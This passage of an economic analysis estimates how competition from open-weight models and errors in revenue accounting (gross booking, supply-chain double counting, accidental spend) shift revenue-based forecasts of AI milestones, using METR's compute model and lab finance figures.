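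OpenAI has committed to buying about $665 billion of compute by 2030, about 13 times its latest annual run rate. Anthropic has commitments of roughly $800 billion, about 10 times its own. In the longer run, the companies can pay only if revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep believing that it will. OpenAI's investors already have doubts. Huxiu reports that OpenAI lowered the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by early November.

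An open model may slow a lab down more by forcing it to match a lower price than by taking its customers. 张 puts OpenAI's gross margin at 39% in the first quarter, so $100 of sales cost $61 to serve and left a gross profit of $39. If 14% of its customers leave for an open model, the cost of serving them goes too, and the gross profit falls to about $34. If OpenAI keeps all of its customers by cutting prices 14%, it still spends the $61, and the gross profit falls to $25, ignoring any extra use that the lower prices bring in. Customers who leave also free up chips that the lab has already agreed to pay for, and its researchers can use those chips.

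A formula from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* gives a rough idea of the delay. In this model, research output is proportional to compute raised to a power, which METR's assumptions put between about 0.5 and 0.9. A lab with 14% less compute would then do 8% to 12% less research. If only a quarter of the compute budget depends on sales, compute falls by 3.5% and research by 2% to 3%.

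If a milestone is five years away, research that runs 2% to 3% slower throughout would delay it by one to two months. The missing 14% has an effect of about the same size in the opposite direction, bringing a threshold forward by 1.6 months. If investors cut their funding in proportion to sales, the delay grows to between five and nine months, much larger than the effect of the uncounted use.

METR did not use its model in this way. The model takes the growth of compute as given and leaves out the economy's effects on AI research, so the calculation is only a sketch. The two effects also apply to different events. Missing use brings forward the date when the total value of AI passes some level, while lost compute delays the date when the best model reaches some ability. An open-weight boom could plausibly do both at once.

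Whether progress slows overall depends partly on who pays for open models. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi argues that closed labs pay for expensive exploration and that open developers get much of the benefit, especially if they train on closed models' outputs. If that is right, money lost by the closed labs slows both groups. Lambert also thinks open developers may not earn enough to cover the rising cost of research. But Nvidia can fund open models from its chip sales, and Artzi suspects that the Chinese state supports some Chinese labs. Such sponsors could keep open models improving for years without revenue from the models, and a revenue-based forecast would not count their spending.

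### Errors that make revenue too large

Several errors have the opposite effect and make a forecast too early. Anthropic's practice of booking revenue gross adds an estimated $5 billion to $8 billion to its run rate, or 4% to 6% of the two labs' combined $131 billion. If revenue triples each year, removing that amount would make the forecast date two or three weeks later.

It is not obvious that a forecaster should remove the cloud provider's cut. The customer paid the full price for Claude, so for a threshold on total spending, gross booking is correct and OpenAI's net booking is too low. But a forecaster who adds the cloud companies' AI revenue to the labs' gross revenue counts the cut twice.

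Adding up the revenue of every company in the supply chain causes a much larger error because it counts some of the same money more than once. A customer's $100 payment to Cursor can be counted as $190 once the lab and the cloud company have recorded their shares as revenue. If revenue triples each year, a forecaster who made this mistake across the market would put the threshold seven months too early, which would nearly offset the delay caused by missing 56% of use. Exponential View's $175 billion figure avoids most of this double counting.

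Some of the money that developers receive buys very little. A consultant told Axios about a client who had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. A run rate that annualized that month's revenue would include about $6 billion from this one mistake. OpenAI's advertising revenue may be another example. Huxiu reports that it has reached $3 billion a year, about 6% of the company's total. Advertisers are paying for ChatGPT's audience, and some would otherwise have bought the same advertisements from Google.

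The missing share can also fall. In Menlo Ventures' survey, open models went from 19% to 11% of large American companies' AI use during 2025. The two labs' combined revenue grew by a factor of 4.6 that year. If the whole market had shifted as those companies did, some of that growth would have come from customers giving up open models, and total use would have grown only by a factor of 4.2.
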